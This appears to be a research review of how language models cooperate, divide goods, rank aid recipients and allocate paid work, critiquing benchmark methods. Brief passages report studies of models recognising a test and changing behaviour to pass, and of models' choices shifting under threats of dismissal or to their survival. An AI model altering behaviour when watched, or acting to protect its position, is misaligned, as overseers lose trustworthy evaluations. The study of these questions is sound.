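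Removing the story had a much larger effect on the prisoner's dilemma. With only a payoff table and options named "Action A" and "Action B", equilibrium play averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose choices had hardly changed when numbers were added, cooperated with itself in 75% of the stories but in none of the bare games. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 98% to none. Only GPT-4o (29%) and Llama 3.3 70B (8%) kept some mutual cooperation.

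This matters more for the ranking of models than for their average. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast differed the most of any two models in the stories, but both always exploited when given only the payoffs, so the bare games showed no difference between them. If the same happens with sharing games, the differences between models that matter most on a job might not show up in a bare labelled game.

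Payoff tables don't always make models selfish. In chicken, the models reached the best total slightly more often without the story. In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike chicken, one option gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, and the models seem to choose such an option when there is no story. That option is also the textbook solution, so the result fits Bin Tareaf's worry that models may repeat the known answer to a famous game.

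Some of the apparent equilibrium play may not involve any strategy. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model tested, played the equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma presented without a story. But in the no-conflict game, where one option is best for everyone, it scored 100% with a story and 0% without one. It most likely chose the same label every time. A competence check can catch this kind of failure, which would have looked like calculated self-interest if only the prisoner's dilemma had been tested.

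Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs lead models to reason in a more self-interested way. They had another model classify the written reasoning of four models. Reasoning about maximizing one's own payoff was 27 points more common in decisions that led to worse totals, while reasoning about everyone's welfare was more common in decisions that led to better ones. These results are consistent with their suggestion but don't test it directly. None of the four models was among those that changed most when the payoffs were visible, and a model's written reasoning may justify a choice instead of causing it.

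### Whether the models recognized a test

Levitt and List's first worry was that people behave better when experimenters are watching. A model can't see an experimenter, but it may infer from the wording that it is in a test. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read 2,666 samples of reasoning from ten models for signs that a model had recognized a test and changed its behaviour to pass. Sonnet flagged nine samples (0.34%), and no more than 2% of any one model's samples.

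That is reassuring, though the check could have missed cases. For half of the models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning. A model could also suspect it was being tested without writing that down.

A model can also believe a story is real, recognize the game in it, and give the textbook answer. When asked to name the type of game, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were right more than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began one answer by calling its scenario a "classic coordination game" and then worked out which option people usually settle on. Such recognition weakens the contrast between the stories and the labelled games, because capable models may have treated the stories as labelled games too. Choices in the prisoner's dilemma still differ greatly between the two, which suggests that models use the story even when they know what game it contains.

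### A story that changed little

The main evidence on the other side comes from a shared-fund game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the fund. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members of the group. If all seven are in one group, a copy gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns most by giving nothing while the others give. If everyone gives everything, each copy ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gives anything.

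Each round, the copies also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. In the original version, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, while o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, contributed 5.39.

The researchers then rewrote the rules as a "community project initiative", in which community members made investments. Llama's average contribution rose only from 18.71 to 18.79. o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama, and the researchers concluded that the story had not changed either model's basic behaviour.

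That conclusion is safer for the ranking than for the average. In the original version, o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69.3% of its decisions, compared with 45.7% in the story. That drop is hard to call no change, although it could be chance. The researchers ran the story only once, compared with five runs of the original. One run contains 105 decisions, but the copies see and react to each other's contributions, so those decisions can all drift in the same direction.

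The story also kept most of the game, including the number of tokens, the multiplier and the formula for earnings. It invited the community members to think about their own best approach and "potentially for the community's overall success", which may have nudged o1-mini towards contributing. The test shows that renaming the parts of a game can leave a model's behaviour unchanged when the payoffs stay visible. This agrees with the finding that Llama 3.3 70B hardly reacted when Cobben and colleagues added numbers to their stories. The test doesn't show what either model would do with a real community budget, where nobody supplies the formula.

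### Different stories, different rankings

The content of a story can affect choices much more than the presence of a story. Robinson and Burden also compared prisoner's dilemmas set in the real world with ones set in imaginary worlds. On average, the setting made almost no difference, and GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of both. But it made a large difference in particular kinds of story. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the setting was real and 37% when it was imaginary. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar drop.

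The order of the models changed with the topic too. In stories about global politics in the 21st century, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 75% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74% and GPT-4o 70%. In stories about sporting events, Llama cooperated 26% of the time, Claude 44% and GPT-4o 50%. A researcher who used only the political stories would have found the three models similar and missed Llama's much lower cooperation in the sporting stories.

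These changes were not random, since a simple statistical model using only the topic, the relationship, the type of world and the order of the options predicted 70% to 74% of the choices correctly. Some of the unpredicted choices reflect sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter. Swapping the labels of the two options changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the same method can still be used to find which features of a situation make a model cooperate.

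GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both appear in three of the studies, so we can roughly test whether they rank in the same order across them. The measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-fund game, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Average contribution out of 20 tokens | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma stories, Cobben and colleagues | Both sides cooperate | 79% | 84% |
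| Prisoner's dilemma stories, Robinson and Burden | Cooperative choices | 59% | 47–48% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs alone, Cobben and colleagues | Both sides cooperate | 29% | 8% |

Llama cooperated more in the first two tests and GPT-4o in the last two, so neither model was consistently more cooperative. Which model cooperated more differed even between the two sets of prisoner's dilemma stories. This may be because Robinson and Burden told the models to consider only the current situation and ignore future consequences, which removes a common reason to cooperate. Their stories also include sports and social events, whereas those in the other set mostly involve serious risks.

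*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) placed the prisoner's dilemma and the shared-fund game in three settings where the moral choice conflicted with the most profitable one. Models differed in how often they acted morally and in how consistent they were when the game, the moral setting, the opponent's behaviour or the threat to their own survival changed. A game score may therefore predict one model's behaviour fairly well and another's badly, and a correlation across all models would not show this difference.

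### From cooperation to division

These are all cooperation games, in which a player decides whether to act for the common good or for itself. None of them involves dividing a fixed sum among several people. This limits what they show about fair division, because the main ideas of fairness usually lead to the same choice in such games.

A model that cooperates in Robinson and Burden's stories could be trying to maximize the total payoff, help the worse-off player or make the payoffs equal. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both exploit, each gets 1. Mutual cooperation therefore gives the highest total, 6, and the highest payoff for the worse-off player, 3, and both players get the same amount. Cobben and colleagues scored their scenarios by total payoff, by the worse-off player's payoff and by a third measure that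 combines the two. The same outcome scored best on all three measures in 90% of scenarios, and the exceptions were all in the game of chicken.

A model dividing a bonus pool can pay by output, pay by hours or pay everyone equally. These rules give three different bonus sheets, and none of them corresponds to "cooperate". A model that cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma, however the researcher presented it, could still choose any of the three.

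The model's role also differs. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, models recommend an action to a person who makes the choice, and the paper leaves models that act for themselves to later research. None of the models in these cooperation studies opens a timesheet or submits a payment. Replacing a bare game with a story changes one part of the situation, and giving the model a job with tools changes several more.

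None of these studies answers the question directly, because none gave the same models both a sharing game and a matched job with tools. Researchers could adapt Wang and Navarro-Martinez's design to do this. They would give each model the standard dictator game, then the bonus task as a labelled game, as a story and with tools. At each step, they would check whether the average changes and whether the models stay in the same order.

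Some of this would be easier with models than with people. A researcher can run the same model in the game and on the job, so differences between students and managers aren't a concern. Models also don't remember earlier runs unless the researcher supplies that memory, so playing the game can't influence behaviour on the job. Wang and Navarro-Martinez needed control groups to rule out such an influence.

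The number of models would limit such a study. Running one model a thousand times measures its average very precisely but doesn't add to the number of models being ranked. With 15 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant, far above the 0.14 that is typical for people. Several of the 15 would probably come from the same company, which would reduce the effective number further. A study of this size could show that the averages differ or detect a strong link between games and jobs, but it would be unlikely to detect a weak link.

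## Which idea of fairness do models apply when they divide goods among other people?

Dividing a few indivisible objects among several people reveals more about a model's idea of fairness than cooperation games do. Making outcomes equal, avoiding envy and maximising the total benefit often require different splits, so the model has to favour one of these aims. The model also receives none of the objects, so self-interest can't explain its choice.

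### Equal outcomes or no envy

Hosseini and Khanna took ten such problems from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe gave to people in 2007. Each problem states how much a few people value each of three to six objects, and three problems also include money to divide. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models nearly the same instructions as the questionnaire, which asked for the fairest allocation. They collected 100 answers to every problem from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

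In one problem, three people divide three objects and 5 units of money. They value the objects like this:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 get objects 1, 2 and 3, which they value at 45, 40 and 45 respectively. If person 2 also gets the money, everyone's share is worth 45 to them, but person 3 envies person 1 because person 3 values object 1 at 50. If person 3 gets the money instead, nobody envies anyone, but the shares are worth 45, 40 and 50.

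Of the people who answered, 55.1% chose the equal split and 12.7% chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal split in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. Gemini proposed the envy-free split in 4% of its answers, and no other model proposed it.

The models differed from people mainly in how rarely they made outcomes equal, and this gap did not depend on money. In a problem without money, 32.6% of people chose the only perfectly equal split, compared with one GPT-4o answer in 100 and none from the other three models. Across all ten problems, the models mostly returned Pareto optimal splits, even when some recipients did much better than others. They also returned many envy-free splits, but only Claude did so more often than people (51.1% against 43.8%).

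The models may have judged other splits fairer, or they may have failed to find the equal ones. Their explanations suggest that they often assigned objects one at a time, giving each to someone who valued it highly. This can produce an envy-free split or the greatest total value, but it rarely produces an equal split, which requires comparing whole shares. The explanations also contained errors, such as incorrect comparisons between values.

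Two further tests help separate preference from skill. In the first, Hosseini and Khanna told the models that they cared about a particular kind of fairness. When the goal was to minimize inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in about 17% of its answers and the other models hardly ever did. In the second, they removed the need to search by offering a menu of four or five splits, mostly the ones that people had chosen most often. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal split more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Llama picked it in less than 1% of its answers and Gemini in less than 2%, with Gemini most often picking the split with the greatest total.

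So GPT-4o and Claude seem to have recognized equality as fair without being able to construct it, while Gemini and Llama did not choose it even when it was on the menu. The menu is not a neutral test, though, because it left out splits that people found unappealing. Every model's most common choice also changed when Hosseini and Khanna added the share of people who had chosen each option.

There are 729 ways to divide six objects among three people, and a current model can check them all with a short program. The search failures are therefore unlikely to persist, so the menu results are now the more useful part of this experiment.

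### What "fair" meant in larger problems

Ten hand-picked problems may not be typical. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) used tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and fifteen objects. It asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the objects "fairly", without defining the word.

With so many random values, an envy-free split may not exist, so they mainly scored a looser standard called envy-freeness up to one good. A split meets this standard if any envy one person has of another would disappear once a single object was removed from the other's share. If a split falls short, the score measures by how much. Suppose Ben values his own share at 30 and Ana's at 100, including 40 for the object he values most. Without that object, her share is worth 60 to him, so the score is 30/60, or 0.5.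 The split's score is the lowest such figure for any pair of people.

The table gives average scores, along with those of an algorithm that picks the split with the largest product of the values people place on their own shares. That product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so the algorithm avoids leaving anyone with very little.

| | Envy-freeness up to one good | Share of the greatest possible total |
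|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Largest product | 100% | 86% |

The models came close to the greatest possible total value but left a lot of envy. This pattern was stronger when Cookson and colleagues made some people value everything more than others did. The greatest total then comes from giving almost everything to the people with the highest values. The algorithm kept envy within the standard but reached a lower total. The models kept the total high, and their scores for limiting envy fell quickly.

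Whether this counts as unfair depends partly on what the numbers mean. If the values are in dollars, maximizing the total has an obvious appeal. If they are ratings, a person could get more by rating everything higher. Spliddit, a website that divides goods for its users, prevents this by giving everyone 1,000 points to spread over the objects. On 4,835 real Spliddit problems, the models left less envy than on random problems in which each person's values also added up to the same total. The real problems are mostly small. An earlier draft of *Don't Try This at Home*, by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, reported that about 68% of them involve three people and 63% involve six objects.

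When there were exactly as many objects as people, the models tended to give everyone one object, even if another split had a higher total. They seemed to be following a simple counting rule in these cases.

The two experiments' results seem to conflict, because the models often avoided envy in the first but left plenty of it in the second. Both results could come from a habit of giving each object to whoever values it most. This causes little envy when people's tastes differ and their totals are similar. But when Ana and Ben divide the laptop, desk and lamp, it produces the 90 and 40 split, which has the greatest total and leaves Ben envious. Such cases become more common as problems get larger and more uneven.

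### Context, layout and the word "fair"

Cookson and colleagues described the division problem in three ways: as a dead parent's heirlooms split among siblings, as a company's machines split among its teams, and neutrally, as objects split among people. The scores hardly changed. But only a short description differed between versions, so the test doesn't show that circumstances don't matter. A model might respond to facts about the siblings, such as a long rivalry or one of them having cared for the parent.

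The layout of the numbers had a small effect. Usually, each line listed one person's values for all the objects. When each line instead listed everyone's values for one object, which makes it easy to see who values that object most, Claude and Gemini reached higher total value and left more envy, while GPT-4o barely changed. The paper's introduction reports the opposite effect on fairness, so the direction of that effect is uncertain. If the layout does matter, how the models divide the objects depends partly on which comparison is easiest to make.

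Naming the standard had a larger effect. When the instructions defined envy-freeness up to one good and asked for a fair split that met it, all three models left less envy, but their scores still fell as people's totals diverged. Cookson and colleagues then stated the same condition as a pure mathematics problem, without the words "fair" or "allocation". GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady in this version, but Claude still favoured the total.

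GPT-4o and Gemini could satisfy the standard in uneven problems, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain why they hadn't done so when the task was about fairness. Something in the request to divide goods fairly seems to have led them to favour the total. A manager who wants a particular rule would therefore do better to write it as a formula than to ask for fairness and name the rule.

The models gave all of these answers without written reasoning, because the instructions allowed only the final allocation. This makes it much harder to divide fifteen objects among five people. It also favours a rule that treats each object separately, so the preference for maximising the total may be weaker in models that work through the problem first.

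### Judging a share

*Fair Like Us?* includes newer models but asks them to judge a division instead of making one. In each question, the model is one of four people sharing ten objects. It has to say whether its share is acceptable in some questions, and whether it would like to swap with somebody in others.

The researchers had ten answers from each of 150 people. They paired every person with one run of each model and gave that run the same questions in the same order, which produced about 1,500 matched answers per model. Agreement ranged from 55% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Phi-4, a small open-weight model. It was 61% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model they tested. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would give about 50% agreement. No model could match everyone, because people also disagreed with one another. Agreement was highest for shares so small or so large that people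 mostly gave the same answer.

Where models and people disagreed, the models usually applied the stricter standard. When only their own share was visible, people accepted 80% of shares that were proportional or met one of two looser standards, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33%. When everyone's share was visible, people accepted 86% of these and GPT-5.6 Terra 19%, probably because it could then see a share it preferred to its own. Most models accepted envy-free splits more often than people did and nearly everything else less often.

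The models also treated swaps more uniformly than people did. When a swap benefited both sides, every model accepted it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. The models almost never accepted a loss to help someone else. Neither the story's setting nor instructions to be generous or selfish consistently changed their judgements.

When objects are indivisible, there is often no envy-free split, so somebody has to accept an approximate one. A model that insisted on strict envy-freeness when dividing goods among other people might reject a division that all the recipients would have accepted. The researchers suggest that this could block agreements in a negotiation.

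But it is uncertain whether the strictness would carry over to dividing goods among other people, which raises a different question from judging one's own share. The written reasoning of three models depended heavily on the question. When the models saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, their main criterion in 75–100% of cases was whether it reached a quarter of the total value. When the question was whether to swap, and the split wasn't envy-free, they reasoned mainly about their own gain in 65–97% of cases, but an outside allocator has no gain to consider. The researchers also trained two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but only by copying the most common answer, and Gemma 3 became much worse on the swap questions.

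The 2024 models that left so much envy and the newer ones that reject splits causing envy differ in both age and role, so their results can't show whether models now divide goods differently. A useful test would have the same model divide the objects and then judge the result from each person's position.

### Need

All these problems describe people only by what they want and leave out how badly off each person was to begin with. The maximin rule doesn't usually account for this either, because it is usually applied only to the shares in the division itself. If two households want the same vacant flat and both value it at 100, maximin ranks both choices equally, even if one household is sleeping in a car and the other is staying with relatives.

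Surveys in Western countries have found that people judging claims for help consider need, whether claimants caused their own hardship, what attitude they show, what they give back and whether they belong to the same group as the person judging. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) builds requests for aid that vary in the cause of the hardship, the claimant's race and gender, and the kind of aid. It also asks whether models should copy these judgements, since people tend to penalize claimants whose trouble began with a mistake or an addiction.

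*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to choose between two defensible next steps in 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each step represented one of four principles: benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's wishes and justice. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases from real disease data, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. All 11 models chose the justice option at a higher rate than any other, picking it in 57–70% of the cases that offered one.

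Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models put equal distribution ahead of need, but their labels make this hard to accept. They counted a step as "equality" when it concerned whether a very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, was justified on a limited budget, which is closer to cost control than to equal shares. The study also mainly contrasted the four principles, so a model that chose "equality" was typically choosing it over a patient's benefit or wishes rather than over a sicker patient's need.

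In the same study, the models' choices depended much more on who was making the decision in the story than on which model was answering. The associations were 0.50 and 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Much of this may come from how the cases were written. For the GPT models, 324 of the 357 answers to cases involving justice were about committees. A model could choose justice only where the case offered it, so committees and justice were bound to go together. Changing only the decision-maker in each case would be a fairer test.

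### Ranking homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using real records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Long-term housing with support is scarce there, and households that don't get it receive emergency shelter. Official policy gives priority to the most vulnerable households.

The first experiment used ten pairs of household profiles that an earlier study had shown to untrained people. Eight models, the newest from early 2025, chose which household in each pair should get the long-term housing, ten times per pair. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the household with the lower risk and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the one with the higher risk. Favouring lower risk is a defensible way to use scarce housing, but the opposite of the local policy. When the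 models saw household details without the predictions, they chose consistently within each pair but favoured vulnerable households in some pairs and promising ones in others. The untrained people's choices had been similarly mixed.

The larger test used the answers that 1,584 single adults, families and young people gave to official questionnaires between 2021 and 2024. To keep the records confidential, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households in each group, and an algorithm turned the model's choices into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole process.

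The two rankings from the same model had little in common. Their agreement was between 0.13 and 0.25 for Llama and between 0.03 and 0.48 for DeepSeek, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The answers that most influenced a ranking changed from run to run, and sometimes included answers that the household had left blank. The two models' rankings also differed from each other.

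The models' rankings showed almost no agreement with the official scores. Agreement ranged from −0.20 to 0.22 for the main score, which adds up points from the questionnaire, and from −0.03 to 0.16 for a second score used in St. Louis. However, the models' rankings barely agreed with each other when the task was repeated, so they couldn't have agreed closely with the official scores. The models were also asked only which household to prioritize, without being told that the policy favours the most vulnerable, so they had no reason to follow it.

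The official scores are a doubtful standard too. Critics say the main one is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. Pokharel and colleagues tested how well each ranking predicted who received intensive help. They measured the chance that a household that got it ranked above one that didn't, which would be 0.5 for a random order. For single adults, the main official score reached 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57, so neither the models nor the official scores predicted the outcome well. Who gets housing also depends on what is vacant.

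### Steadier rankings

A year later, the same team used these records again in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote the instructions to define a vulnerable household as one likely to need services again within two years even after receiving help, and they asked for a short reason with each choice. Both studies tested Llama 3 8B on about 40% of the pairs. The table shows how closely its two rankings agreed in each study.

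| Records | First instructions (Spearman's correlation) | Revised instructions (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The studies' different measures can't explain the improvement, since Kendall's tau is usually lower than the other measure for the same pair of rankings. A tau of 0.90 means that the two rankings put 95% of pairs in the same order. Other changes to the procedure may have helped, but most of the earlier instability evidently did not come from the model's size or from the random choice of pairs. The first study shows what a model does without a rule for who should come first, while the second shows how consistently it applies a rule it is given.

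A steady ranking can still rest on contradictory choices. A model may put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. For three households there are eight possible sets of choices, and two of them are circular like this, so a model that chose at random would produce circles in a quarter of all threes. If r is the share of threes that are circular, then with many households the consistency score is approximately

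ζ ≈ 1 − 4r

which is 0 for random choices and 1 for choices without circles. The three small models in the 2026 study scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so between about 2% and 5% of threes were circular. Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings from run to run but, on most of the records, the most circles, and Llama had the fewest circles. A team choosing a model by only one of these measures would pick a different model depending on which it used.

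The small models seem to have sometimes contradicted themselves even about households that were far apart in the ranking. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular threes stayed about the same however long the list of households was. If the models had erred only between similar households, that share would have fallen as the list grew, because most threes would then have included households that clearly differ.

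They found much the same with 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, where the instructions set out the five levels of urgency that triage nurses use. Agreement between runs was about 0.9, and the circles remained. But the 2026 study did not compare its rankings with the nurses' levels or the official homelessness scores, so it does not show whether the steadier rankings are any closer to official priorities. A model that always ranked households in the same wrong order would get a perfect score on both measures.

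## Do models put equality or output first when they hand out paid work?

Paid work has to be assigned repeatedly, whereas a flat or a family heirloom usually goes to one recipient for good. Envy is often unavoidable in one-off divisions like those in *Fair Like Us?*, but a model that assigns jobs every week can keep pay even by giving the well-paid job to a different person each time.

Two benchmarks test whether models put equality or output first when they hand out paid work, and their results seem to conflict. In Fish and colleagues' work roster for *EconEvals*, most models kept pay nearly equal, although this cost the firm a lot of revenue. In the small town of *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, all 20 models spread paid work less evenly than a random draw. GPT-4.1 was tested in both and behaved like the majority each time.

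### Equal pay on a roster

In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the model assigns tasks to four workers over 30 periods. The workers' productivities are 1, 7, 13 and 19. Larger tasks pay more, and revenue is highest when the most productive workers get the large tasks. Before submitting an assignment, the model can look up the results of earlier periods and reread its own notes.

An example with invented task sizes shows why maximizing revenue conflicts with equal pay. Suppose each period brings two tasks of size 6 and two of size 1. A worker's pay equals the size of their task, and a task's revenue is its size times the worker's productivity.

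| Assignment | Pay of worker 1 (productivity 1) | Pay of worker 2 (productivity 7) | Pay of worker 3 (productivity 13) | Pay of worker 4 (productivity 19) | Revenue per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tasks to the most productive | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 200 |
| Large tasks to the least productive | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Average when the model alternates | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 140 |

Alternating makes everyone's pay equal and costs 30% of revenue, about what equal pay costs in the actual task. A model that treats equal pay as a requirement can't earn more with a different schedule, because equal pay here means that everyone does the same total amount of work, and revenue then depends only on the workers' average productivity.

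To score a run, Fish and colleagues use λ, the position between the most equal outcome (0) and the most productive one (1). Suppose the most equal outcome has revenue of 70 and a pay gap of 0, the most productive has revenue of 100 and a gap of 60, and the model ends with revenue of 82 and a gap of 12. Then

λ = [(82 − 70)(100 − 70) + (12 − 0)(60 − 0)] / [(100 − 70)² + (60 − 0)²] = 1,080 / 4,500 = 0.24

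This run is 40% of the way to the most productive outcome on revenue and 20% of the way on the pay gap. The score averages these two figures, weighting each by the square of its range, so the gap gets four times the weight because its range is twice as large. If we recorded revenue in units a tenth as large, the revenue endpoints would be 700 and 1,000, and this run would score 0.39. We can therefore compare scores between models that face the same endpoints, but not between tasks with different endpoints.

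The score also doesn't account for waste. A run with revenue of 76 and a gap of 12 scores 0.20, the same as a run with revenue of 70 and a gap of 15, which is worse on both measures.

### Sixteen models, mostly near equality

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models, and most scored close to the equality end of the scale. GPT-4.1 scored 0.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.01 and GPT-5 scored 0.23. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the main exception, at 0.69.

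These are strong choices, given that the instructions named two goals without weights. A model that weighted both equally might have aimed for the middle, but GPT-4.1 gave up essentially all the revenue that equality could cost. One plausible reason is that a model can easily check whether pay is equal but not whether revenue could still be higher. A model would also score 0 if it treated equality as a requirement and only then tried to raise revenue.

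A low score could also come from a lack of skill, because a model that assigns tasks carelessly could appear to favor equality fairly strongly. In the invented roster, a model that assigned tasks at random would earn 140 per period on average, the same as under equal pay. After 30 periods, the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid workers would typically be about 33, compared with 150 if the large tasks always went to the same two people.

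To separate ability from values, Fish and colleagues compute a competence score from runs of the same task with only one clear goal. If a model can't raise revenue when told to do only that, its score of 0.00 is weak evidence of what it values.

The reliability score measures how consistently a model trades off equality against output. Some models jumped between the extremes, so their average was a compromise they seldom chose.

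Jumping between extremes is a concern mainly for scores in the middle of the scale. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a model averaging 0.01 can have reached the productive extreme in at most one run in a hundred. GPT-5's 0.23 could come from a steady lean towards equality, or from full equality in about three quarters of its runs and the productive extreme in the rest. Gemini's 0.69 is ambiguous in the same way, and the reliability score is needed to tell these patterns apart.

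### A mayor with twelve residents

The town's mayor assigns each job to one of twelve residents, which are smaller language models with three-letter code names. The jobs are research questions and mathematics problems, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. Each sequence groups problems on which the same residents tend to succeed, so the strong residents stay strong throughout. A sequence takes about 100 rounds because the mayor can reassign a job after a failure.

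The researchers measure output as return on investment, the number of solved jobs relative to the computing cost of the residents' answers. They measure inequality as the Gini coefficient of the number of jobs each resident received. Job counts stand in for income because every assignment earns a commission. They report evenness, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and multiply it by the return to get a combined score.

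If k of the twelve residents share all the jobs equally and the rest get none, evenness is k/12. GPT-5, which ran with high reasoning effort, had an evenness of 0.42, about the same as if five residents had shared the jobs equally. Kimi K2 had the highest evenness of the 20 models, 0.64, which corresponds to between seven and eight residents.

The table compares some of the models with four simple rules that the researchers also ran.

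| Allocator | Evenness | Return | Combined score | Rank among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: the resident with the fewest jobs so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 | |
| Rule: one of the few residents with the highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 | |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 | 3 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 | 5 |
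| Rule: a random resident | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 61.7 | 27.6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 | 20 |
| Rule: one of the six residents with the highest returns so far | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 | |

The researchers conclude that most models are utilitarian by default, meaning they put the group's output ahead of equality. They also note that the ranking has little to do with general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but came 19th as mayor.

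### Inequality without much output

The models divided jobs very unequally, but mostly without the higher output that "utilitarian" implies. On a scale from the rule that picks whoever has the fewest jobs to the rule that picks the highest earners, the models went 45% to 77% of the way in inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, but at most 37% of the way in return. GPT-5 shared jobs the most unequally, yet its return was only 14% higher than that of the fewest-jobs rule, which shared them almost equally. Grok 4 shared jobs far less evenly than that rule and had a lower return.

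The researchers' explanation is that some models relied on the wrong information. The mayor's instructions list each resident's results on standard AI tests, and the mayor also sees each resident's actual performance during the simulation. The number of jobs Grok 4 gave each resident correlated strongly with test results (0.88) but only weakly with actual performance (0.26). For DeepSeek V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. The explanation fits Grok 4 well but GPT-5 less well, because GPT-5's assignments followed actual performance (0.74) almost as closely as DeepSeek V3's did.

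Grok 4's mistake is like that of an employer who hires on qualifications and ignores results. The model misjudges who is productive, and this error would lead to unequal pay even in a model with no particular view on equality.

The combined score doesn't help separate judgement from values. The researchers chose a product so that an allocator couldn't do well by pursuing one goal at the expense of the other. But the two most one-sided rules in the table outscored all 20 models, and choosing residents at random outscored 15. The compromise rule, which picks from the top six, did worst of all. Its return was about the same as that of random choice, so most of the gain in output must come from finding the few most cost-effective residents.

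Differences near the top of the ranking are also too small to rely on. The paper reports two combined scores for Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary instructions, 28.0 and 30.2, and the higher one would put it first instead of fifth.

### Promises, threats and appeals

The researchers then tried to make the mayors fairer by adding a sentence or two to the instructions for the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked models. They tested a promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position, a threat of dismissal, and two moral appeals. One appeal was based on fairness as a principle of justice, and the other on the idea that members would accept a mayor who shared work in a balanced way.

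The promise and the threat each raised evenness by 0.08 on average, but lowered the return by 7.3 and 6.3 points, or roughly an eighth. The appeals raised evenness by only 0.02 and 0.03. The paper seems to have swapped the labels of the two appeals in places, so it isn't clear which of them raised it more.

Some models responded far more than others. Under the threat of dismissal, Claude Sonnet 4's evenness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its return fell from 71.8 to 53.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's evenness didn't change with the promise and rose by 0.05 with the threat. Kimi K2 became the most even mayor of all when it was promised a stronger position, but its evenness of 0.78 was still below the 0.82 from choosing residents at random.

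The researchers infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments, but the difference could come entirely from an order in the prompts. The promise and the threat both begin with "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", while neither moral appeal contains an order. Adding a condition with the order and no consequences would test this.

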